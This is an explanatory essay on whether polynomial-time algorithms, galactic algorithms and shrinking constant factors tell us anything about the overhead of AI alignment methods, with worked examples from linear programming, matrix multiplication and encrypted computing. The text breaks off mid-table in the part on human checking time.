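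The record may also be biased, because researchers tend to find simple algorithms before complicated ones, and simple algorithms tend to have small exponents. If some useful problem had no algorithm faster than n⁵⁰, people might never discover that it was in P, so we can't tell from past improvements how many such problems there are.

### Restricting the thesis to natural problems

In *The P versus NP Problem*, Stephen Cook, who helped found the theory of hard problems, claims only that a *natural* problem has a feasible algorithm if and only if it has a polynomial-time one. He adds this restriction to allow for artificial cases, such as a program requiring n¹⁰⁰ steps, which could never finish even on an input of size 10.

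He also gives a possible counterexample to his own version. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that, for any family of graphs of a certain broad type, a computer can test whether a graph belongs to the family in O(n³) steps. The exponent is small, but the constants in their method are so large that nobody could run it. Later writers call such methods galactic algorithms. Researchers have a separate, practical method for one of these families, the graphs that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. Cook knew of no practical method for another, the graphs that fit into three-dimensional space without any two loops being linked.

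Cook answered that each potential counterexample disappears once somebody finds a feasible algorithm for it. This makes the thesis a prediction that is hard to refute, because somebody could always find a practical algorithm later. The word "natural" also makes it hard to refute, because without an independent definition, a defender can call any problem that doesn't fit unnatural. Cook generally excluded classes of problem defined by an adjustable parameter, but he granted that the word needed explaining.

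### Fixed sizes and typical inputs

The standard objection is that a polynomial-time algorithm can be slower in practice than an exponential-time one. In Aaronson's example, an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The exponential formula gives only about 1.01 steps for a million items, and it stays below even n¹⁰⁰ for every size from 2 up to about 260 billion. A large constant can also make a polynomial-time algorithm impractical. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an algorithm taking 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n steps, which is linear but couldn't finish on an input of any size.

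These formulas are invented, and Aaronson replies that algorithms that fit them rarely turn up. He thinks this fact about the world needs an explanation, but he doesn't offer one. *The Theory of Actually Computable Functions*, written about twenty years after the thesis, takes a similar view. It lists the "test of time" among the evidence for the thesis, and the thesis's neglect of constant factors and program length among the problems.

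Another objection, which applies even when the formulas are ordinary, is that a statement about what happens as n grows without limit has no logical consequences for the sizes people use. Chess on the ordinary board, for example, has finitely many positions, so a table could in principle list the best move in each, and perfect play would take constant time. To say anything about the difficulty of chess, complexity theorists have to study n × n boards, which nobody plays on. As Aaronson notes, no finite number of experiments can confirm or refute an asymptotic claim.

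Aaronson accepts that this objection has some merit but denies that it entitles people to dismiss such results whenever they dislike them. For example, someone who doubts that quantum computers will ever be useful might say that the constant factors are too large for any problem of human interest, but they would then have to defend that definite prediction.

Bounds in complexity theory also normally cover every input of a given size, including ones that never arise in practice. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and most theorists believe that none exists, yet programs solve many large examples from industry. Theorists therefore study average difficulty as well. For instance, they know that the discrete logarithm, a problem used in cryptography, is as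 hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. But calculating an average requires a probability for each possible input, and it is hard to say what a typical industrial formula looks like. According to the encyclopedia's notes, the worst case is often the more reliable measure unless one makes fairly specific assumptions about inputs.

### Linear programming

Linear programming, a problem Edmonds raised in his digression, best tests the thesis. The goal is to choose quantities that make a total as large as possible within certain limits. In the usual notation, this means finding the list of numbers x that maximises cᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b, where A, b and c are given.

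Suppose a workshop earns $200 for each bench and $300 for each table. Each item takes one day of work, and ten days are available. A bench uses one plank and a table uses three, and there are 18 planks. With x benches and y tables, the workshop wants to maximise 200x + 300y, with x + y ≤ 10 and x + 3y ≤ 18, and neither quantity below zero. The permitted combinations form a four-sided region on a graph, and a best answer always lies at a corner:

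| Corner (benches, tables) | Profit |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | $0 |
| 10, 0 | $2,000 |
| 0, 6 | $1,800 |
| 6, 4 | $2,400 |

George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the profit improves. Starting with nothing, it might move first to six tables, because tables earn more, and then to six benches and four tables. Both neighbours of that corner earn less, so it stops.

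With more variables, the region can have far more corners than limits. A cube in d dimensions needs only 2d limits but has 2ᵈ corners. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly squashed cube on which Dantzig's rule for choosing the next corner leads through every corner. With 100 variables, that is about 10³⁰ moves. In everyday use, though, the method typically needs only a few times as many moves as there are limits. Businesses relied on it for decades before anyone knew a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem.

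Leonid Khachiyan found a polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming in 1979. His ellipsoid method encloses the possible answers in an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere, and tests its centre. If the centre violates a constraint, the method uses that constraint to discard half of the ellipsoid, then draws a smaller ellipsoid around the other half. Ladha and colleagues give its bound as O(n⁴L), where L is the number of bits needed to write the problem down. But the method was too slow to replace simplex. With 100 variables, each round shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by only about half a percent, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 465 rounds. Geometry fixes this rate, so the method runs little faster on easy problems than on hard ones.

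In 1984, Narendra Karmarkar introduced an interior-point method, which moves through the middle of the region instead of around its edge. Its bound was O(n³·⁵L). Interior-point methods became standard in commercial software alongside simplex.

| Method | Worst case | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, 1947 | Exponential | Fast |
| Ellipsoid, 1979 | Polynomial | Slow |
| Interior-point, 1984 | Polynomial | Fast |

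The thesis that polynomial time means feasible would have failed as a guide to choosing a linear programming algorithm in 1980, since it favoured the ellipsoid method, which was polynomial but impractical, over simplex. It was much more accurate as a claim about which problems are feasible. People could solve linear programs in practice, and the problem did turn out to be in P. A practical polynomial method followed within five years of the ellipsoid method.

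The lower exponent explains only part of that improvement. For 1,000 variables, going from n⁴ to n³·⁵ divides the bound by about 32, but interior-point methods also tend to finish in far fewer rounds than their bound allows. Pravin Vaidya's work in the late 1980s lowered the exponent further, to 3 and then 2.5, and by 2020 it had fallen to about 2.38. Ladha and colleagues describe the 2020 bound as tied to the time it takes to multiply matrices.

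### Why simplex works

For half a century, nobody had a good theoretical account of why simplex is so fast. Averaging over random linear programs gave encouraging results, but real ones look nothing like random tables of numbers. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a measure between the worst case and the average, called smoothed analysis. It adds a little random noise to every number in a linear program and averages the running time over that noise. The smoothed complexity is the highest such average for any starting program. When the noise's standard deviation, σ, is 0, this is the worst case, and as σ grows it approaches the average case.

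Spielman and Teng proved that a version of simplex has polynomial smoothed complexity. This version projects the region of permitted answers onto a plane, like a shadow, and follows the corners on the shadow's outline. An opponent can build a region whose shadow has exponentially many corners, but only by coordinating the numbers precisely, and a little noise removes most of those corners.

With d variables and n limits, the original bound was of order n⁸⁶ × d⁵⁵ / σ³⁰. For 100 variables, 1,000 limits and noise of 0.01, that comes to 10⁴²⁸ moves, so the result explained the speed of simplex only in the sense that polynomial growth is better than exponential. Later researchers lowered the bound greatly, and in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), Eleon Bach and Sophie Huiberts brought it down to about d²·⁷⁵ × (log n)¹·⁷⁵ / √σ. That is roughly 90 million moves for the same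 example, leaving out the constant factor. They also proved that no version of simplex can depend much less on the noise than theirs.

Ninety million is still far more than the few thousand moves expected in practice, so the explanation is incomplete. The noise is also unrealistic. A bench in the workshop's problem uses no glass, and measurement error won't change that zero to 0.003. Real linear programs contain many such exact zeros, and this form of smoothed analysis alters them all. It still gives a plausible reason why the bad cases hardly ever occur.

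### A generalisation from cases

The thesis that polynomial-time problems are feasible is false if taken literally, because P contains problems that need n¹⁰⁰ steps. Its defenders can still make a weaker claim, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as an argument from experience. When people can solve a problem for all the inputs that interest them, it is usually because somebody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, and when they can't, usually nobody has found one. This pattern holds for the problems people have chosen to study, but no theorem guarantees that it will hold for the next one.

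If a problem resembles matching or linear programming, a first polynomial algorithm is a good reason to expect a usable one later, even when the first is hopelessly slow. The usable algorithm took about five years to arrive for linear programming and twenty for polynomial factoring. There is less reason to expect one for a problem that few people work on or that is unlike these past cases, and whether alignment proposals are similar enough to benefit is a separate question. There is also less reason to expect constants to fall than exponents. Researchers publish the exponent of nearly every new algorithm, so anyone can track its decline, but big-O notation lets them leave out the constant.

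## Do large constant factors shrink once a method exists?

Few papers state their constants, so the evidence is limited to a handful of closely followed cases. Some methods that once looked hopelessly slow are now in daily use. For others, decades of work have improved the asymptotic bound without making the method any more practical.

### Galactic algorithms

The computer scientist Richard Lipton wanted a name for algorithms with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody ever uses to compute anything. His colleague Ken Regan suggested "galactic", and Lipton (2010), in *Galactic Algorithms*, gave four reasons to value them anyway:

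- Their techniques may make other algorithms practical.
- Changes in computer hardware may make them practical.
- Later researchers may improve them until they are practical.
- They can disprove a conjecture about how hard a problem is.

Only better hardware and later improvements would make the original algorithm usable. An algorithm can disprove a conjecture or provide a technique that is valuable elsewhere even if nobody ever runs it. Lipton wrote that techniques carry over to usable algorithms "all the time", but he didn't count cases.

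A huge bound may also reflect the proof more than the algorithm. Lipton's *Testing Galactic Algorithms* (2011) points out that researchers often publish whichever bound is easiest to prove. A procedure that provably settles within n¹⁰ steps might settle much sooner, and running it on tiny inputs can reveal this.

### Strassen's method

The standard way to multiply two n × n matrices (tables of numbers) takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the answer. If you split each matrix into four blocks, the standard method needs eight block multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, plus 18 block additions or subtractions. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n²·⁸¹ steps.

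The standard method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes 2n³ − n² additions and multiplications, and one round of Strassen's method takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n², which is fewer from n = 16 upwards. But Pogue and Nicolici (2025), in *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures*, list eight earlier implementations on ordinary processors and graphics chips that became faster than the standard method only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. Much of the difference comes from moving intermediate blocks in and out of memory, which the operation count leaves out.

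Improvements to the standard method also raise the crossover point. In the comments on Lipton's post, the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected to calling Strassen's method galactic, because his students implemented it every year and found crossover points in the tens. Others replied that the students were comparing it with a plain version of the standard method, and that a tuned version runs about ten times faster on modern processors. One commenter calculated that making the standard method ten times faster would move the crossover point to 155,201.

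Programmers now use Strassen's method, but the gains are small. In *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2018), one round of the method ran up to 1.11 times as fast as NVIDIA's library, overtaking it at a matrix size of 1,536. Two rounds reached 1.19 times, overtaking it at 7,680. The saving in multiplications alone would give 1.14 and 1.31. Further rounds rarely help, according to *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2016), because the extra additions and memory traffic soon cancel the saving, and rounding errors get worse.

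*FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes code for each type of chip, keeps intermediate results close to the processor, and predicts for each multiplication whether a Strassen-type method will be faster. It outperformed standard libraries by about 8% to 18% on the matrix sizes that language models use. Pogue and Nicolici instead designed circuits that do the extra additions at the same time as the multiplications. A conventional design needed 1.3 times as many multipliers as their circuits did with two rounds of Strassen's method, even for matrices as small as 24 × 24.

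Strassen's constant also fell slightly, from 7 to 6 and then to 5 (Schwartz and Zwecher, 2025, *Towards Faster Feasible Matrix Multiplication by Trilinear Aggregation*). Two proofs had shown that 6 was the minimum for any version of a certain standard form. Researchers reached 5 by first converting the matrices into a different representation, which the proofs didn't cover.

### Faster methods with larger constants

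Victor Pan's 1982 method multiplies 44 × 44 matrices with 36,133 multiplications instead of 85,184, and its exponent is about 2.773. According to Schwartz and Zwecher, its constant was 737.4, so it could beat Strassen's only for n above 10⁶⁰. Two later researchers cut the constant to 8.08, at the price of moving more data. If Strassen's constant is 5, the crossover by operation count is now about 1.4 million. Reducing the constant 91-fold lowered the crossover by more than 50 orders of magnitude because the two exponents differ by only 0.034. In general, if a method's constant is c times its rival's and its exponent is lower by d, the crossover is at

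n = c^(1/d).

Most later methods that lowered the exponent are far less practical, because they save work only by combining an enormous number of small multiplications at once. Schwartz and Zwecher cite a dozen papers whose methods apply only to matrices with n above 10¹⁰⁰. Every method they know of starts from blocks either smaller than 10,000 or larger than 10¹⁰⁰.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs settled the exponent of matrix multiplication at exactly 9/4, though many researchers had expected 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the history. The previous record was about 2.37. OpenAI reported an upper bound below 2.258 in late September and lowered it to 9/4 in October, and the matching lower bound followed in November.

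The October proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Outsiders soon found other proofs, including one in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) that replaces part of the original theory with a simpler tool. Pass (2026) wrote down an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, but he still called it galactic, with "enormous" constants for which he gave no figure.

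His construction shows where the size comes from. Its basic step obtains m + 2 products of polynomials from m multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. Repeating the step in more and more variables can bring the exponent as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(m − 1)) / log(1 + 2/m).

This is 2.367 for m = 10, 2.261 for m = 100 and 2.251 for m = 1,000, so m must be large to get close to 9/4. The number of multiplications in the construction also grows with the number of variables, from 100 for two variables to 10 billion for ten when m = 10. The algorithm then uses the finished construction as a single step, just as Strassen's algorithm uses its seven multiplications.

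The table applies the crossover formula to a method with exponent 9/4, where c is the ratio of that method's constant to the competing method's.

| c | Beats the standard method above | Beats Strassen's method above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 240,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 million | 58 billion |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

With a constant of 1,000, the method could be useful for some existing problems. With a constant of a million, the smallest matrix worth multiplying this way would have 10¹⁶ entries and take up 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

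OpenAI's lower bound doesn't rule out a small constant. Maier reports the bound as at least n²·²⁵ / 2 multiplications or divisions to multiply two n × n matrices, for every n ≥ 2. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the standard method. The bound therefore allows a method that uses 1/2,000 as many of these operations at that size, though nobody knows whether one exists.

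Ideas from the impractical methods may still prove useful. *Simultaneous Matrix Multiplication by Tensor Contraction Aggregation* (Solomonik and Bläser, 2026) reinterprets the work of Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, whose 1987 method led to most of the later records. From it the paper derives algorithms of moderate size that compute several separate products together. Their exponents are far from the record, but they improve on Strassen's, and the algorithms might be practical.

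### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, and return an encrypted answer that only the data's owner can decrypt. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first fully homomorphic scheme, which can in principle run any computation. Each encrypted value contains random noise, which grows with every operation and would eventually make the answer unreadable. Gentry removed most of this noise by running the decryption procedure on the value while it was still encrypted, but this takes a great deal of computing.

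Gentry estimated at the time that a web search with encrypted keywords would take about a trillion times as much computing as an ordinary one. A commenter on Lipton's post suggested Gentry's scheme as an example of a galactic algorithm. Lipton replied that cryptographers had a good record of making galactic algorithms usable. The cryptographer Jonathan Katz pointed out that the scheme already had a working, though inefficient, implementation, and Lipton conceded the point.

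In 2011, Gentry and Shai Halevi reported that refreshing one value took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the security level. Léo Ducas and Daniele Micciancio got this below a second in 2014, and Ilaria Chillotti and colleagues got it below a tenth of a second in 2016. The security settings differ, so the speed-up can only be measured roughly, but it is at least a few hundredfold. Gentry's original scheme never became practical, and most of the speed-up came from new schemes, much as interior-point methods replaced the ellipsoid method in linear programming.

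A tenth of a second is still slow for an operation on a single bit, which an ordinary processor can do in less than a billionth of a second. Some schemes pack thousands of numbers into one encrypted value so that a single refresh covers them all, and others avoid refreshing. Since 2024, for example, iPhones have been able to look up a caller on a company's server without revealing the number. The lookup is a short calculation, known in advance, so its designers can choose settings that keep the noise low enough until the end.

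Encrypted computing always takes more resources than the same computation on readable data, so unlike Strassen's method, it has no crossover point. Users have to decide whether the privacy is worth the overhead.

### Checking a result without repeating the work

Suppose a powerful computer reports that C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick test that compares A(Bx) with Cx, where x is a list of n random zeros and ones. The test takes at most 3n² multiplications and misses a wrong answer at most half the time, so 20 repetitions with new lists reduce the chance of missing it to less than one in a million. For n = 10,000, they take at most 6 billion multiplications, or 0.6% of the trillion that the standard method needs to compute the product. This proportion is 60/n, so it tends to zero as the matrices grow.

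In the early 1990s, theorists showed that the result of any computation can come with a proof that a checker can verify by reading a few randomly chosen places. Producing such a proof took a polynomial amount of work, but still far too much to attempt. In 2012, Srinath Setty and colleagues built a working system and reported that their refinements had reduced the work by 20 orders of magnitude. A 2015 survey by Michael Walfish and Andrew Blumberg described the field as close to practical. Checking a proof took little work by then, but producing one for a general program still typically took at least thousands of times as much work as running the program.

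Specialised proofs take much less computation. In 2013, Justin Thaler devised a proof for matrix multiplication that adds only about n² steps to computing the product of two n × n matrices. General proofs found a use in cryptocurrencies. Zcash, launched in 2016, uses them to show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. One user does the heavy computation needed to produce a short proof, which saves work for the thousands of other participants who can check it.

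In 2024, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang also generated proofs that a 13-billion-parameter language model had processed a text correctly. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to generate on a graphics chip. Processing the text normally takes about a second or less, so the overhead was probably around a thousandfold.

### Constants that stayed large

Robertson and Seymour's method for recognising families of graphs remains galactic. It relies on a test for whether a large graph contains a given small one as a minor, which means that deleting some edges and points and merging others would leave the small graph. If the large graph is tangled enough, the algorithm can delete a point in the middle of the tangle without changing the answer. Once no large tangle is left, it splits the graph into pieces and searches them. But the proof guarantees a point to delete only when the tangle is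 enormous, and the search time grows exponentially with the size of the largest tangle that can remain. Lipton repeats the theorist David Johnson's remark that, for any graph that fits in the known universe, one would prefer an algorithm taking n⁷⁰ steps to one taking constant time, if the constant were one of Robertson and Seymour's.

The exponent has since fallen from 3 to 2, and in 2024 Tuukka Korhonen, Michał Pilipczuk and Giannos Stamoulis brought it almost to 1. The constant is still far too large for the general method to be useful.

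A newer example comes from satisfiability. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that satisfiability with at most three variables per clause (3-SAT) takes at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI's bound has the form

2^(C × n × ln ln n / √(ln n))

for some unstated constant C. This is better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments only when C × ln ln n is less than √(ln n), and both sides grow very slowly. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated that this requires more than about 10³² variables if C is 2, 10¹²⁶ if C is 3, and 10³⁵¹⁷ if C is 10. They then worked out the constants in the proof of OpenAI's best bounds. For formulas with at most a few clauses per variable, the proof guarantees no saving until the number of variables and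 clauses together has more than a billion binary digits.

Such crossovers can fall a long way without becoming useful. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best existing ones. For formulas with one clause per variable, tighter proofs lowered the estimated crossover from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰ in less than a month. That is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶.

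Majdoddin also found that better constants alone can't solve the problem. A calculation from the main term of the running time shows that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can gain on general 3-SAT formulas below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's algorithm falls outside that class, but Majdoddin estimates that its crossover would stay near 2³⁷⁰⁰⁰⁰ even with plausible but unproved improvements. The problem lies partly in the algorithm itself and not just in loose analysis, because OpenAI's main algorithm tries every assignment below about 2^(10 billion) variables. Both companies said their algorithms weren't meant to be run. The algorithms fit the last of Lipton's reasons, since their value lies in disproving a conjecture.

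### Why some constants fell

Demand and money don't fully explain the difference. Few operations matter more to the computer industry than matrix multiplication, yet the methods that followed Pan's have stayed unusable for over 40 years, and Strassen's saves less than a fifth of the running time. Encrypted computing improved by orders of magnitude when it had far fewer users. It offered something that no faster method could, so some users would accept a large overhead. A faster way to multiply matrices has to beat a standard method that engineers keep improving.

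Pogue and Nicolici's specialised circuits made Strassen's method worthwhile for small matrices, but earlier advances in processors had favoured the standard method and raised the matrix size above which Strassen's was faster. Specialised hardware should help encrypted computing more, because ordinary chips suit it badly. In 2021, DARPA, the US military's research agency, began funding chips designed for it. Its programme manager said at the time that a calculation taking a millisecond on a laptop could take weeks on a server when encrypted.

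Restricting the problem has been a more reliable way to reduce overhead. Caller lookup, Thaler's proofs and the separate test for graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges all have low overhead because they give up generality. This helps only people whose problem fits the restriction, and it leaves the general method's constant factor unchanged.

Whether a constant shrinks also seems to depend on its source. The first systems for encrypted computing and for proofs were slow largely because of design choices that later researchers could replace. The record-setting matrix methods and Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm get their advantage from combining huge numbers of pieces, so they gain little on small inputs. This distinction is easier to draw in hindsight. In 2009, few people could have known that the overhead of homomorphic encryption came largely from replaceable design choices.

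These cases are also a biased sample, since people mostly write histories of methods that became useful. When a reader of Lipton's post asked what share of the algorithms at the leading theory conferences were galactic, another reader guessed 95% at two of them and 75% at a third. That was an anonymous guess, and a proper count would have to follow every slow method from its first publication, including those nobody tried to improve.

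## Which parts of the polynomial-time argument carry over to alignment?

The argument that polynomial overhead is acceptable for alignment because polynomial time counts as feasible relies on evidence about algorithms. That evidence depends on an agreed measure of problem size, machines that can simulate one another with limited overhead, the fact that combining polynomials gives another polynomial, and a long record of slow algorithms being made fast. Only some of these conditions hold for alignment. Alignment also uses people's time, which complexity theory doesn't count.

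### What does n measure?

In the analysis of algorithms, n is normally the length of the input. For alignment overhead, n could be the baseline's training compute, parameter count, task length or a capability score, and researchers have no convention for choosing among them.

How fast overhead grows can depend on whether it is measured against model size or task length. Suppose a task consists of yes-or-no decisions, and a proposal makes the model work through every combination of answers so that people can compare the outcomes before it acts. A task with 10 decisions then takes 1,024 runs instead of one, whatever the size of the model. Tests of increasingly large models on ten-decision tasks would show a constant overhead factor, while tests of one model on increasingly long tasks would show the number of runs doubling with each added decision, to about a million at 20. Both results would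 be correct, but the second matters more because people give more capable models longer tasks.

Recent trends show how the candidates for n relate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert would need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

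The table extends these trends and adds an invented proposal whose overhead starts at 10% and grows with the square root of compute.

| Year | Training compute | Capability index | Time horizon | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | start | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | +14 | 3.3 | 22% |
| 2 | 25 | +28 | 11 | 50% |
| 4 | 625 | +56 | 116 | 250% |

This overhead is polynomial in compute and grows as roughly the two-thirds power of the time horizon, which is also polynomial. But it is exponential in the index, doubling every 12 points.

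Some theory supports treating compute and task length as interchangeable here. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derived from a model of AI progress that the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to compute's, though they describe their experimental evidence for this as limited. If the result holds, each quantity would be a fixed power of the other, so switching between them would change a bound's exponent but not its class. Task length is also getting harder to measure, since METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

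The index is a worse choice for n because its scale is a convention. Replacing every score x with 2ˣ would rank all models in the same order, but the hypothetical overhead would become polynomial in the score. The relationship between points and compute isn't stable either. For models without reasoning training, Epoch AI reports only 6 points a year. A claim that overhead is polynomial in capability therefore means little without a specified scale. Baseline compute is a better default because doubling it means the same thing to everyone, but a bound in compute must also cover what happens as tasks get longer.

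### Can one method align any AI system?

The class P is the same on every reasonable machine because each machine can simulate the others with at most a polynomial slowdown. No comparable theorem lets developers transfer an alignment method from one AI design to another. Even if one existed, a polynomial bound on overhead would be too loose, since it would permit squaring the resources required.

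Christiano at first hoped for something much stronger. In 2017, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor described his disagreement with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wanted to build AI on principles they understood from the start. Christiano wanted to align the "messy" systems that machine learning produces. In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, doubted that aligned systems could be as efficient as unaligned ones, because he expected them to be more complex and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. Christiano replied that he wanted a way to turn an arbitrary AI system into an aligned one with O(1) extra work, meaning an amount that never exceeds some fixed limit.

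Dai asked what the O(1) was relative to, and suggested the work of building the original system. If Christiano meant a single transformation that took a fixed amount of work and could align any AI system while keeping it just as efficient, Dai thought such a transformation obviously didn't exist. He gave no reason, but "any AI system" includes systems deliberately designed to be impossible to align. Taylor had made the related point that if Christiano's approach failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI system is far easier than converting every bad one.

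Christiano then withdrew O(1) as too strong and changed what the method would apply to. He would start from a research programme, such as the search for better deep learning methods, instead of an arbitrary finished system. The method would use the programme's hardware, types of model and training algorithms to build an aligned system that could compete with whatever the programme would otherwise produce. Ideally, the extra effort would be sublinear in the effort invested in the programme. This answered Dai's question about the variable, but Christiano no longer claimed to cover everything. He expected such a method to exist for some programmes and not for others. He thought that showing it was impossible for a particular programme would at least help persuade people to handle that programme with care.

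Dai also objected that developers might know how to align the systems produced by research programme A and those produced by programme B, but not a system that combined ideas from both. He concluded that they would have to treat all the world's AI research as a single programme. Christiano planned to handle A, then B, then the combination, starting with the combinations that developers seemed most likely to use. He expected that success with A and B would often carry over, though some interactions would create new problems, and he thought the plan was unlikely to work without new concepts. Algorithms don't need this extra work, because combining two polynomial-time procedures always produces another one.

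Christiano guessed that overhead would be sublinear, but he didn't claim to have shown that this was achievable, and he also found linear overhead quite plausible. He told another participant that an aligned system might plausibly cost 0.1% more to run or 1,000% more. He worried, for example, about a system that learns to predict how people will judge translations and then searches for the translation with the best predicted judgement. If aligning such a system always required overhead proportional to its size, his most ambitious goal would be impossible.

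### When overhead compounds

Dai's objection was about whether alignment is preserved when developers combine methods, but the combined overhead also needs to stay acceptable. Multiplying a constant factor by itself a fixed number of times gives another constant, but it can be a much larger one. The table shows the total factor when each generation of AI systems multiplies the overhead of the one before.

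| Factor per generation | 10 generations | 25 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 34 million |

If the number of generations isn't fixed, the total overhead isn't even constant. If each generation uses ten times the compute of the last, a system that uses C times as much compute as the first comes log₁₀ C generations later. An overhead factor of 2 per generation then compounds to 2^(log₁₀ C), or about C⁰·³, and a factor of 1.1 compounds to about C⁰·⁰⁴. A proposal with a constant overhead factor in each generation would therefore meet only the polynomial standard.

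Overhead multiplies across generations only when each new generation incurs the overhead of earlier ones again, which usually doesn't happen in ordinary development. If three models cost 1, 10 and 100 units to train from scratch, and alignment adds 10% to each, the total also rises by 10%, from 111 units to 122.1. The same is true of delays when each generation takes a fixed time. Ten generations that take 13.2 months each instead of 12 finish 10% later.

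In iterated amplification, a person and an AI system work together to produce a better system, and the overhead from each round could either add or multiply. If each new system worked by consulting the previous one, and each layer doubled the compute needed to run it, ten rounds would multiply that compute by 1,024. The distillation step is meant to prevent this by training a new model to give the same answers in a single run. Each round then adds the compute for training a new model, and the overhead would multiply only if distillation failed to remove the compute needed to run the earlier layers.

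Reinvestment also makes losses compound. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems as a population that grows by earning resources to make more copies. In each generation, an aligned system gives up a fraction c of those resources to provide a service to people. After k generations without rewards or failures, a fully aligned lineage has (1 − c)ᵏ times as many copies as a rival lineage that gives up nothing. Lo and Zhao assume that an AI generation lasts between three months and a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations. If c is 10%, the aligned lineage is 7% of its rival's size after 25 generations and about three millionths of it after 120.

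People can offset this loss. In the model, they reward an aligned system with probability s and a self-interested one with probability 1 − s, and the reward is worth a fraction B of a system's normal earnings. Natural selection favours full alignment if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c.

With 90% accuracy and a c of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Without such rewards, selection can still favour some alignment if people restore aligned systems first after failures that hit a whole lineage. The share of aligned behaviour is then at most p / c, where p is the chance of such a failure in each generation. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the limit is 20%. The model shows how a small recurring overhead can matter more than a large one-time overhead, but it doesn't estimate c for any real alignment method.

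### A much shorter track record

The argument from experience rests on thousands of natural problems, but there are far fewer alignment proposals to learn from. Hubinger compared eleven in 2020, counting only those meant to build advanced AI directly through machine learning. Several were variants of amplification, so there are fewer than eleven independent cases. Nobody has tested any of them on the kind of system it is meant for.

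Even if all eleven proposals had turned out to be competitive, and they had been a random sample of possible proposals, that would only rule out failure rates above about 24% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about three thousand successes in a row.

Algorithms are also easier to improve than alignment methods, for two reasons. First, the problem stays the same. Linear programming was the same problem in 1984 as in 1947, so every improvement lasted. Alignment methods have to work on new kinds of systems, and Christiano required his aligned versions to keep up as the ingredients improved. Second, a computer scientist can prove that a faster algorithm still gives correct answers. An alignment method with less overhead may have less because it no longer aligns the system, and ordinary tests may miss the failure if it shows up only in unusual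 situations.

Ladha and colleagues note that later improvements to polynomial algorithms include smaller constants, special treatment for easy cases and better use of hardware. Developers can expect similar savings on an alignment method's computing costs, since training software and chips improve. But these savings usually make the unaligned baseline cheaper too, so they lower alignment's dollar cost without necessarily lowering its overhead.

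### Human time doesn't grow like compute

Complexity theory counts all steps equally, but alignment methods combine two very different resources, computing and human judgement. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. People's time does not get cheaper in the same way. Suppose human checking adds 10% to the cost of a computation today. If the trend continued for ten years and wages stayed the same, the computation would cost about 1/54 as much, and the same checking would add about 540% to its cost.

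The effect on speed follows Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and the rest becomes N times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

This never exceeds 1/s, however large N becomes. Take a project with 900 hours of work that AI can speed up and 100 hours of human checking, so s is 10%. Suppose only alignment requires the checking, and an unaligned project would skip it.

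| AI speed | AI work | Human checking | Total | Speed-up | Overhead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours | 1 | 11% |
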